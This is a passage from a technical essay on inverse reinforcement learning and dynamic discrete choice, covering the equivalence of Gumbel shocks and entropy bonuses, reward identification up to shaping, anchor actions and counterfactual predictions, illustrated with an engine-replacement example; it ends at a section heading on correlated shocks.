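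In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead assume that people plan with only part of the scene in mind. They estimate from a driver's actions how he directs his attention, and show that this approach differs systematically from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Their large test used driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers were artificial agents, so how well the method works on people at that scale is still unknown.

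An analyst might also examine how the decision maker reached a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. She makes the same call in both cases but reaches it by different steps. If Alice were a computer program, we could read those steps, provided that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance. For a human Alice, we would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

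## Whether choice data can tell the accounts apart

An analyst who has only a log of states and actions cannot tell whether the decision maker responds to hidden payoffs or values entropy. Any given log is equally likely under both accounts of the noise, so collecting more data would not favour either one.

### The equivalence theorem

Suppose two owners face the same states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. One receives an independent Gumbel shock with mean zero and scale σ for each action at each date. The other has no shocks but gains σ for each unit of entropy in his choice probabilities. The two then have the same soft action values and choice probabilities. If they start in the same state, each history of states and actions has the same probability for both. Kang proves this for σ = 1, and econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, a page of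 software documentation, gives the formulas for any scale.

Both derivations of the logit rule lead to the same soft Bellman equation, so they give the same action values and choice probabilities. The probability of a history depends only on the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the starting state, so it is also the same under both accounts.

The theorem requires a finite number of actions, because the largest of infinitely many independent Gumbel shocks would be infinite. It also requires the shocks and the bonus to have the same scale. An analyst who doesn't know the rewards cannot check this, since doubling the rewards and the noise together leaves every choice probability unchanged.

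A nonzero mean μ for the shocks doesn't change the choices, provided it is the same for every action. It only raises every soft action value by βμ/(1 − β), which is about 5.2 in the engine example with the Gumbel's usual mean of 0.577. If the shocks to replacing averaged 0.5 more than the shocks to keeping, the owner would behave as if a replacement cost 1.5 instead of 2.

The methods for fitting the models are just as closely related. Sanghvi and colleagues show that Hotz and Miller's method and Aguirregabiria and Mira's refinement of it maximise the same kind of likelihood as maximum causal entropy and Rust's nested fixed point. The methods differ only in the policy they use to value the future. If one fits a log of the expert's choices better than another, the analyst learns about the approximations but not about why those choices vary.

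### Every distribution of shocks has a matching penalty

The tie between shocks and entropy is one case of a more general result. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, studied players who learn from their opponents' past moves, and proved a theorem about single choices along the way. Suppose a chooser sets his own choice probabilities p(a) to maximise

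Σ p(a)x(a) − C(p)

where x(a) is the payoff of action a and C is a convex penalty, meaning that each further step towards certainty costs more than the last. For almost any distribution of additive shocks, some penalty C produces the same choice probabilities at every set of payoffs. The theorem requires only that the shocks have a positive density everywhere and that the choice probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.

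A chooser with shocks collects the payoff of the action he picks plus the shock attached to it. The penalty C(p) is minus the average shock he collects when he chooses with probabilities p. For Gumbel shocks it equals −σ times the entropy, which is how the entropy bonus arises. For two actions and mean-zero normal shocks it is −τφ(z), where τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks, φ is the standard normal density, and z is the point with a share p of the standard normal distribution below it.

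These two penalties are very similar. If the normal shocks have the same standard deviation as Gumbel shocks with scale σ = 1, an owner who replaces half his engines collects an average shock of 0.72 under the normal and 0.69 under the Gumbel. If he replaces 17.5% of them, the averages are 0.47 and 0.46.

The converse does not hold, because some penalties match no distribution of shocks. Hofbauer and Sandholm's example is C(p) = −Σ log p(a) with four or more options. If shocks cause the noise, improving option B shifts fewer choices away from option A when option C has already improved, because some of the choices that would have moved from A to B have already moved to C. Under the logarithmic penalty, improving B can shift more choices away from A after C improves, provided that a fourth option is chosen most of the time.

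Random utility is therefore the more restrictive theory, and data on choices among three or more options could in principle reject it in favour of a penalty. When there are only two options, as in the engine problem, choice data can't do this, because for every smooth penalty of this kind some distribution of shocks gives the same choice probabilities.

### Free rewards fit anything, and so do free shocks

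So far the two models being compared have had the same rewards. In practice the analyst estimates the rewards, which makes it easier for each model to fit the data. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, prove that for any shock distribution with a density and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some set of utilities produces those probabilities. This helps Hotz and Miller's method, which has to convert observed frequencies into values and can now do so with normal shocks as well as Gumbel ones. But it also means that choice probabilities alone cannot rule out any such distribution unless the analyst restricts how the utilities vary.

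The engine example shows the extent of this freedom. The analyst sees an owner replace 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones, but does not know the owner's costs. Each row below gives the costs that reproduce those frequencies under one model, with σ = 1 or normal shocks of the same spread. The last column gives each model's predictions if both costs double while the noise stays the same.

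| Model | Cost of replacing | Cost of running a worn engine | Good and worn engines replaced now | Good and worn engines replaced if costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel shocks or entropy bonus | 2.00 | 1.00 | 17.5%, 47.5% | 5.0%, 53.0% |
| Normal shocks | 2.18 | 1.09 | 17.5%, 47.5% | 3.9%, 53.0% |
| Boltzmann mistakes | 2.20 | 0.80 | 17.5%, 47.5% | 4.3%, 44.9% |

All three models fit the original log perfectly, but doubling the costs separates the Boltzmann-rational owner from the other two. His hard action values also double, so he favours keeping a worn engine slightly more strongly than before. An owner with shocks switches to replacing most worn engines, because the shocks now matter less and he behaves more like a perfect chooser with costs of 2 and 1. The two predictions for worn engines are about two standard errors apart after 150 observations of such engines at the new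 costs. Distinguishing Gumbel from normal shocks would take observations of more than a thousand good engines.

Haile and colleagues proved a counterpart to Norets and Takahashi's result, in which the payoffs are fixed and the analyst matches the observed choice frequencies by choosing the distribution of the shocks. Their theorem is about games, but it also covers a single chooser. Suppose keeping an engine is worth 1 less than replacing it, yet the owner keeps it 90% of the time. The analyst can explain this by assuming that replacing has no shock and that keeping has a shock of +1.5 nine times in ten and −13.5 one time in ten. The shock to keeping averages zero, and the owner keeps the engine whenever that shock is positive, because 1.5 is more than the payoff difference of 1. Haile and colleagues extend this to any number of actions, using shocks that are either independent or identically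 distributed across actions.

These shocks look contrived, and an analyst who knows something about the hidden payoffs could reject them, but she would be relying on that knowledge instead of the log. A good fit in one setting is evidence for an account only if the analyst had already limited both the rewards and the shocks.

### Changes that break the tie

Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare behaviour across related problems. These tests need some limit on how the distribution of the shocks can change between problems. One such limit is an assumption they call invariance, that changing the payoffs does not change the distribution. Without any limit, the analyst can choose a new distribution for every problem and again fit any behaviour.

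The same caution applies to the equivalence theorem. If every new option has its own independent Gumbel shock, and the entropy bonus counts every new option, the two owners still behave identically after the options change. A change in the problem separates the accounts only where their explanations of the noise imply different things about how it carries over. The table gives each account's most natural prediction for a one-off choice, except in the row on doubled payoffs, which covers repeated decisions like the owner's.

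| Change | Hidden payoffs | Entropy bonus | Costly information | Boltzmann mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option | No old option gains | Old options lose in proportion | An old option can gain | Old options lose in proportion |
| A copy of an option | No effect if copies share a shock | The pair gains | No effect | The pair gains |
| All payoffs double | Closer to perfect choice, and preferences can flip | Same as hidden payoffs | The expert learns more | Log odds exactly double |
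| One state becomes more common | No effect within a state | No effect within a state | More of the action that suits the common state | No effect within a state |
| The same question again at once | Same answer if the shocks last | Answers vary | Same answer | Answers vary |
| A choice between menus | Wants every extra option | Wants every extra option | Ignores useless options | Avoids bad options if he foresees errors |

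The first row contains a test of every random utility model with additive shocks, whatever their distribution. In these models, removing an option can never make a remaining one less likely to be chosen. Removing several options gives further conditions. Suppose a commuter takes the bus half the time when the only alternative is walking, 30% of the time when a train is also available, and 30% when a tram is available instead of the train. With all four options, she must take the bus at least 10% of the time. The probability that she prefers the bus to walking but prefers both the train and the tram to the bus is 50% − 30% − 30% plus her bus share with all four options, which cannot be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a full set of such conditions holds if and only if some random utility model fits the choices. The choices of the students who counted red and blue balls for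 Dean and Neligh violated even the simplest condition, which is evidence for costly information in that task.

Changing the payoffs is the most common test in experiments on games, but researchers usually estimate a new noise scale for each set of payoffs, which hides any failure of invariance. Among the exceptions Haile and colleagues list, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey tested whether the distribution of shocks was fixed and rejected that hypothesis. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found that one distribution predicted behaviour poorly across several games, and suggested that the noise varies with the size of the payoffs. But Monica Capra and colleagues explained behaviour at different payoffs in one game with a single distribution. If noise often grows with the stakes, the prediction for doubled costs in the engine example is unreliable under every model in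 that table.

A more direct test is to record more of what the expert sees. If choices look noisy only because the analyst sees less than the expert, as in Rawat and Rust's account of dynamic discrete choice, Zurcher's choices should become almost fully predictable once his log also records free service bays, spare engines and drivers' reports. Under an entropy bonus or Boltzmann mistakes, some randomness would remain however much the analyst recorded. The analyst would have to measure how much noise is left, not just whether prediction improves, because a relevant new variable improves any model.

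### Choosing between menus

People sometimes choose which options they will have later, and these choices reveal whether they expect the noise to help or hurt them. Suppose someone with σ = 1 has a single option worth 0. The table shows how much he expects to gain or lose from a second option.

| Account | Second option worth −2 in every state | Second option identical to the first |
|---|---|---|
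| Gumbel shocks or entropy bonus | +0.13 | +0.69 |
| Control costs, equal default probabilities | −0.57 | 0 |
| Mistakes he foresees | −0.24 | 0 |
| Mistakes he does not foresee | 0 | 0 |
| Costly information | 0 | 0 |

Gumbel shocks and control costs with equal default probabilities produce identical choices from any one menu, but they imply opposite effects of adding a poor option on the menu's value to the expert. Adding the option raises that value under Gumbel shocks, because a favourable shock might make it the best choice, and lowers it under control costs, because avoiding the option takes effort.

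In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015), Drew Fudenberg and Tomasz Strzalecki combine the two cases in one model, derived from axioms about choice. The value of a menu is its log-sum minus κ times the log of the number of options. When κ = 0, this is the usual dynamic logit, in which the chooser always welcomes another option. When κ = σ, it matches control costs with equal default probabilities, and the chooser prefers to remove options whose value falls below a threshold. In the engine problem, every state offers two actions, so κ lowers all future values equally and doesn't affect the recorded choices. The analyst could estimate κ only if some actions led to larger menus than others.

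The timing of decisions also provides evidence. Suppose two options will each be worth 0 tomorrow, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the chooser decides today, he collects the better of two shocks today, which is worth 0.69. If he waits, he collects it tomorrow, which is worth only 0.62 now. On average he therefore prefers to decide today, although waiting carries no penalty and keeps both options open. *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019), by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Strzalecki, showed that the shocks economists usually assume can give flexibility a negative value in this way, which violates axioms that a chooser who learns rationally would satisfy. If Zurcher's shocks were news, such as a driver's report on an engine, he should have preferred to wait for them. If an expert readily postpones decisions, this is therefore evidence that the shocks are hidden information, but it is also evidence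 against the standard way of modelling that information.

### Asking the same question three times

If a person's answers vary because her mood or information changes, they should stop varying when she answers the same question several times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015). The students chose between two lotteries at a time, each paying one of four equally likely amounts decided by a die roll. In some pairs one lottery was better on every roll, in others one was clearly better overall, and in four "hard" pairs neither was clearly better.

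In the first part, the students answered each question several times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew this in advance. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round from the two parts, so they could not build a portfolio of lotteries by varying their answers. They did not see the result of any lottery until the end, so they could not learn anything by trying both options.

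When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still did. Almost all the changes were on hard questions. Agranov and Ortoleva sorted the students by their behaviour in the two parts:

- 61% changed their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they came in a row.
- 23% changed them only when the repetitions were far apart.
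- 6% never changed them.
- 10% fitted none of the models under test.

In one round for each question, the students could also pay one token, or five cents, to have a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who maximises expected utility, even with tastes that change from day to day, would never pay for the coin, because it cannot be better than the lottery she prefers at that moment. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had given different answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

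Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students wanted to randomise. Hidden payoffs that last for a few minutes can explain only the 23%. The same is true of costly information if the students gather no more of it once they have answered. The result does not rule out every random utility model because, as Agranov and Ortoleva point out, fresh shocks could arrive each time someone answers, even when she knows the question is the same. Rust's model has fresh shocks every month, which is more plausible for buses than a change in taste every few seconds is for lotteries.

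The experiment also produced a pattern that counts equally against the entropy bonus and Boltzmann mistakes. Both imply the logit rule, so a student's answers should vary most when the options are closest in value. Yet nobody ever switched when choosing between 98 and 103 tokens for certain, while 39% switched on a hard pair whose average payments differed by 7.25 tokens, when the repetitions were far apart. Adjusting for each student's attitude to risk did not remove the difference between hard questions and the rest. The pattern fits a model in which people are unsure how to value gambles and mix two of them to avoid doing too badly under any way of valuing them. Rawat and Rust doubted that people care about the entropy of their choices, and although these students did randomise on purpose, most of them said they did it for safety.

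In a further experiment with stakes ten times as high, half the participants still gave different answers to one hard question asked three times in a row. In similar tests, 34% did so for a choice between payments at different dates, and 42% for a choice about how to divide money among participants. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the original design in *Beyond Noise* and again found persistent variation, which neither the difficulty of the task nor the load on people's attention could explain. The variation was related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes. Adamo and Coricelli replicated the main findings in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* while tracking participants' mouse movements.

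Researchers dispute how much of this is a real taste for mixing. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people the same choice twenty times at once and found that many mixed their answers even when one option was better in every case. Hedging cannot explain this. Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations for mixing and found that ordinary noise accounted for most of it. A preference for mixing and an inability to rank the options each explained only a small share. The evidence that people vary their answers knowingly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they benefit from doing so.

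## Which rewards can be recovered from choices

Suppose the analyst takes the logit rule with soft action values as given and knows every choice probability and transition probability exactly, along with the discount factor β and the noise scale σ. She still cannot work out the expert's reward, because many different rewards lead to the same choice probabilities. Economists call this a failure of identification. More data of the same kind will not solve the problem, so she has to add an assumption or find a different kind of data.

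### What the log odds reveal

Under the logit rule, the log odds between two actions in the same state give the difference between their values:

σ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, because Hotz and Miller's estimation method starts from it. The engine's owner replaces 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones. With σ = 1, keeping a good engine is therefore worth 1.55 more than replacing it, and keeping a worn one is worth 0.10 more. The analyst can calculate both numbers without assuming anything about the owner's costs.

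But the inversion only compares actions within a state. The owner never chooses between having a good engine and having a worn one, so his choices do not directly show how much he prefers the good one. The 0.10 could mean that replacement is expensive and a good engine is well worth having, or that replacement is cheap and a good engine is hardly better than a worn one.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which is n too few to determine the rewards. In the engine example, the analyst has two frequencies to infer four rewards from.

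### The family of equivalent rewards

The n missing numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues show that the analyst can pick any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that goes with it:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Adding the discounted future value to the reward gives Q(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum of these action values is v(s), because the probabilities add up to one, so the logit rule returns the observed π(a|s). The reward therefore explains the choices perfectly, whatever the values of v(s).

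Subtracting two such rewards shows how they differ. If h(s) is the first reward's value for state s minus the second's, the second reward is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s)

The added terms do not make any plan more attractive relative to another. Each period, they add the discounted expected value of h in the next state to the expert's reward, and when he reaches that state, they subtract h. The additions and subtractions cancel on average, except for the first subtraction, h(s₀), which is the same whatever he does.

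Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change in 1999 for experts who choose perfectly, and machine learning researchers call it reward shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that, in dynamic discrete choice, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ in this way. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for experts with an entropy bonus.

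### A false reward that fits perfectly

Setting every v(s) to zero gives the simplest member of the family, r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call it a pseudo-reward. For the engine's owner, it is −0.19 for keeping a good engine and −1.74 for replacing it, and −0.64 for keeping a worn engine and −0.75 for replacing it. An owner with these rewards would have no reason to plan, since every state has the same value. He would still make each choice with the same probability as the real owner, so no test on the logged choices could tell the two apart.

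The real reward and the pseudo-reward predict different choices if engines begin to wear out faster. Suppose that a good engine, if kept, is now always worn by the next period. For the real owner, the advantage of a good engine over a worn one falls from 1.00 to 0.70, so he replaces fewer worn engines, 40.9%. He also replaces more good ones, 20.3% instead of 17.5%, because keeping one now always leaves him with a worn engine. Under the pseudo-reward, the predicted choices don't change, because every state still has a value of zero and the choices depend only on the rewards, which are the logs of the old probabilities.

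The prediction fails because the pseudo-reward was computed with the old wear rate. Its figure for keeping a good engine includes an average of h over the next states, which assumes a 50% chance of wear. At the new rate, that figure should be 0.45 lower. Ng and his colleagues avoided this problem by making the shaping term depend on the state that actually follows, so that its average changes with the transition probabilities. An analyst who has inferred only one number for each state and action cannot tell how much of that number depends on the transition probabilities and needs adjusting.

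### Fixing the reward of one action

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state. Kang sets out how she recovers the rest:

1. Find the value of each state from the anchor alone, by solving V(s) = r(s,anchor) + β E[V(s′)|s,anchor] − σ log π(anchor|s). This gives one linear equation per state, and together the equations have exactly one solution.
2. Compute every action value from Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s).
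3. Subtract the future to get the reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s′)|s,a].

Suppose she knows that replacing an engine costs 2 in either state. The first step gives V(good) = −2 + 0.9 V(good) + 1.74, so V(good) ≈ −2.57, and then V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 V(good) + 0.75 ≈ −3.57. The second step gives a value of −2.76 for keeping a good engine and −4.21 for keeping a worn one. Subtracting the discounted future values leaves the owner's true rewards for keeping the engine, which are 0 when it is good and −1 when it is worn.

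A wrong anchor can make counterfactual predictions wrong, even though any anchor can reproduce any choice probabilities. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for fitting the log, but not for predicting counterfactuals. All five rewards below fit the owner's choices perfectly. The last column gives the shares of good and worn engines that each reward predicts he will replace if good engines always wear out when kept.

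| What the analyst assumes | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | Predicted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs 2 (true) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 20.3%, 40.9% |
| Replacing has reward 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20.3%, 40.9% |
| Keeping has reward 0 | 0 | −1.18 | 0 | 0.64 | 15.4%, 52.8% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 18.5%, 45.1% |
| Every state has value 0 | −0.19 | −1.74 | −0.64 | −0.75 | 17.5%, 47.5% |

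Setting the reward of replacement to zero is harmless, because its true cost is the same in both states and the error only adds 2 to every reward. If the analyst instead sets the reward of keeping to zero, she ignores the cost of 1 from running a worn engine and concludes that the owner enjoys replacing worn engines. She then predicts that faster wear will make him replace more worn engines and fewer good ones, when he would actually replace fewer worn engines and more good ones. The analyst therefore needs outside evidence about the anchor, at least that its reward does not vary across states.

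*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) attributes much of the difference between the two fields to this choice. Economists make a strong assumption about the anchor to recover the exact reward, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often make weaker assumptions and recover only a set of rewards compatible with the data.

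Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by letting the analyst fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, with any weights on the actions. An anchor puts all the weight on one action, while equal weights and an average of zero give the fourth row of the table. The analyst can take the averages from data instead of assuming them if she has a second dataset that records the rewards of a known mix of actions.

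They also address the bias that arises when there are many states and the analyst has to estimate the choice and transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods, which smooth the data. This bias carries over to whatever she computes from the reward, such as the value of a policy, and makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Their method, debiased inference, computes the quantity from the estimated probabilities and then adds a correction that cancels the main effect of errors in them. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded histories, if the first estimates are accurate enough and no action is too rare. The resulting intervals account for chance in the data but not for a wrong normalisation, so an analyst who used the fourth row of the table would get a narrow interval around the wrong prediction.

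### Restricting the form of the reward

The analyst can assume a reward formula with few unknowns instead of fixing one action's reward. Suppose that replacement costs an unknown amount c in either state, that a good engine costs nothing to run and that a worn one costs an unknown amount m. As in Hotz and Miller's method, the replacement frequencies give V(good) − V(worn) ≈ 1.00. The log odds for a good engine then give c = 1.55 + 0.45 ≈ 2.00, and those for a worn engine give c − m = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00, so m ≈ 1.00.

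Here two frequencies determine two unknowns, so no data are left to test the formula. Rust had 90 mileage intervals and only a few cost parameters, so a bad formula could show up as a bad fit. But a good fit would not prove the formula right, because every reward obtained by shaping the fitted reward fits equally well. The analyst singles out one of these rewards by assuming the formula, so her confidence in that reward can only be as strong as her reasons for the formula.

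Another restriction, common in machine learning, is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. This makes sense when an agent cares only about where it ends up. Cao and colleagues give a test of whether any such reward could explain the observed choices. Under this restriction, both actions have the same immediate reward in a given state, so any preference between them must come from the states they lead to. To explain the owner's log odds when the engine is good, a worn engine would have to be worth 3.45 more than a good one, but to explain his log odds when it is worn, the difference would have to be 0.11. No reward of this kind can fit both, as we should expect, because the owner pays for each replacement.

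Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, relies on this restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of an agent learning to imitate the expert. The classifier gives each move a score of the form g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s), in the hope that training will put the reward in g and the shaping in h. Kang shows that, with σ = 1, the score equals log π(a|s) once the imitation is perfect and the classifier does no better than chance. The Hotz–Miller inversion recovers the same information, so learning anything more about the reward requires assumptions.

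Kang proves that g equals the true reward plus a constant under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, each action has a certain outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact optimum. If any condition fails, the ambiguity can return. For example, the states are not sufficiently connected if a machine alternates strictly between day and night shifts. Adding 1 to every night reward and subtracting 1/β from every day reward then leaves the operator's choices unchanged, because the two changes cancel after discounting.

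This method requires deterministic outcomes, but Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can be identified even when outcomes are random, if each state offers enough actions with sufficiently different consequences. The engine problem meets their condition, so a state-only reward would be unique there if one existed.

### Observing the expert in more than one setting

The analyst can also use data from a second expert with the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts are usually enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition probabilities. The analyst cannot recover the constant from choices, because adding it to every reward does not change what the expert does. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and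 colleagues (2022) turn the requirement on the two experts into one that is easy to check. For each state and action, they write an equation that sets the two experts' rewards equal. With n states, the equations have 2n unknown values, and they identify the reward up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

Suppose the analyst observes one owner whose good engines wear out half the time and another whose good engines always wear out. Both have the costs in the example. With only one owner's log, she could shift the values of the two states freely. With both logs, the equations for replacing a good engine and keeping a worn one require each state's shift to be the same for both owners. The equation for keeping a good engine, where the wear rates differ, then requires the shift to be the same for good and worn engines. Three of the four equations are independent,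 as required, and only the constant remains unknown. Two owners with the same wear rate but different, known discount factors would also be enough.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and it held in all of them. This result is encouraging about the mathematics but less informative about real data, because the simulated experts shared exactly the same reward. Two bus companies with different wear rates may well have different repair costs too. Their managers' choices would also need the same noise scale, or the analyst would mistake steadier choices for stronger preferences. Rolland and colleagues suggest following a single expert as the environment changes, which makes a common reward more plausible. But the expert must then have adapted fully to each new environment, and a manager whose engines have just started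 wearing out faster may not know it yet.

The settings must also differ enough. If the two wear rates were 50% and 51%, the equations would still have a unique solution, but a small error in the estimated frequencies could cause a large error in the reward. Cao and colleagues therefore regard the stability of the equations as a key practical requirement, and Rolland and colleagues calculate how accurately the analyst must know the transition probabilities to trust the check.

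A known deadline can replace a second setting. Suppose the owner will scrap his engines for nothing on a fixed date. In the last period he has no future to consider, so his log odds of keeping an engine equal the differences in immediate reward, 2 for a good engine and 1 for a worn one. A period earlier, the log odds for a worn engine are only 0.27. This fall of 0.73 must be 0.9 times the extra value of a good engine over a worn one in the last period, so that extra value is 0.81. An ordinary log of choices does not provide this comparison between states. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for the method, which requires a reward that does not change over time, a known value at the end and records of many experts approaching their deadlines.

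Some rewards cannot be recovered however many experts the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which actions cannot affect. An owner may hate cold weather, but the analyst cannot infer how much from his choices because he can do nothing about it. In a standard model of a firm's investment, where productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, observing two simulated firms gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. The reward became identifiable once Rolland and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, investment and capital after depreciation.

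### The noise scale and the discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows σ and β. Choices depend only on the ratio of the reward to σ, so van der Laan and colleagues follow standard practice by setting σ to 1 and expressing all rewards in units of noise. This normalization makes it risky to compare estimated rewards between experts, because an expert who seems to care twice as much about costs as another may care equally about them but be half as noisy.

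One dollar price is enough to fix the scale. Suppose the formula with c and m gives a replacement cost of 2 in units of noise, and an invoice shows that replacement costs $6,000. If the owner counts the full amount as his cost, σ is $3,000, and the cost of running a worn engine, which is 1 in units of noise, is $3,000 a period.

An expert who chooses perfectly reveals even less about the scale of his rewards, since multiplying them by any positive number doesn't change his choices. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied an analyst who can place such an expert in environments she chooses. According to Cao and colleagues, she can recover a state-only reward up to an added constant and a scale factor, whereas noisy choices also determine the scale factor if she knows σ.

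The discount factor β is harder to deal with, because every value of β has rewards that fit the log, even when an anchor is known. If the analyst knows that replacement costs 2 and tries different values of β, she infers the following running costs from the same choices.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred cost of running a good engine | Inferred cost of running a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.90 |
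| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The same rate of engine replacement could come from an owner who ignores the future and strongly dislikes running a worn engine, or from one who dislikes it less but also values having a good engine later.

Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor β as known. They note that identifying it requires further assumptions or information, and cite Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). In the engine example, if the analyst also knows that a good engine costs nothing to run, only β = 0.9 fits. If she mistakenly believes that it costs 0.1, she will infer β = 0.70 from the same log. In larger problems, β enters the equations in a more complicated way, and several values can satisfy the same restriction.

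### Predictions that do not need the exact reward

When the reward is identified only up to shaping, a counterfactual prediction is still safe if it is the same under every reward in the family, as some predictions are. Kang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that counterfactual analysis is impossible for methods that identify the reward only up to shaping. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies which counterfactuals can be identified. The table shows the predicted shares of good and worn engines that the owner will replace under his true reward and under the pseudo-reward log π(a|s).

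| Change | True reward | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| The owner may no longer replace good engines | 0%, 43.0% | 0%, 43.0% |
| Replacement costs 1 more | 8.2%, 30.6% | 8.2%, 30.6% |
| Replacement costs 50% more | 8.2%, 30.6% | 8.4%, 39.7% |
| Kept good engines always wear out | 20.3%, 40.9% | 17.5%, 47.5% |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 14.6%, 36.9% | 17.5%, 47.5% |

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the prediction for a removed option holds in general. The shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and removing an option changes neither, so the terms still cancel for every plan the expert has left. The prediction is also not trivial. The owner replaces fewer worn engines under the ban, because a good engine is worth less to him when he cannot replace it.

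Adding a known amount to a reward is equally safe, because the true and false rewards still differ by the same shaping terms. A percentage increase is not safe, because it changes the two rewards by different amounts. The true cost of replacing a worn engine is 2, so a 50% increase adds 1, but the cost under the pseudo-reward is 0.75, so the same increase adds only 0.37. The analyst therefore has to know the price rise as an amount in units of noise. If she knows only that the price will go up by $3,000, she also needs σ in dollars to convert the rise.

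The difference in value between two policies can also be recovered from choices. Starting from a good engine, the owner's own policy costs him 8.15 on average, while replacing every worn engine and no good ones would cost 6.21. Under the pseudo-reward the figures are 5.58 and 3.64. Both are wrong, but the difference is still 1.94. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the pseudo-reward gives the correct difference for any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. An analyst therefore does not need an anchor to find out which of two maintenance rules has lower recorded costs, and by how much.

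Predicting behaviour does not always require the exact reward, even in the difficult case where the transition probabilities change. Rolland and colleagues show that a prediction for a new environment is safe if watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a simulated grid where exogenous wind pushes the agent, which means that no number of experts could identify the reward. After four experts with different wind patterns, however, a fifth added no information, and a reward that fitted all four also gave the best policy for a new pattern. In the investment model, observing two firms with mildly variable productivity was enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose productivity varied far more. This condition for a safe prediction depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factors, so an analyst who knows both can check it before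 estimating any reward.

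## Shocks that are correlated across options or over time

The rewards recovered in the engine example all depend on the logit rule, which follows from hidden payoffs only if the shocks are independent. Rust assumed that the shock to replacing an engine is independent of the shock to keeping it, and that this month's shocks are independent of next month's.

Assuming that shocks are independent across actions did little harm in Rust's model, because Harold Zurcher had only two actions. A choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their shocks. If the shocks tend to rise and fall together, that difference varies less, and the owner behaves as if the shocks were independent with a lower σ. With three or more actions, the shocks of some pairs can be more strongly correlated than those of others, and a single σ cannot account for that.

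### The red bus and the blue bus

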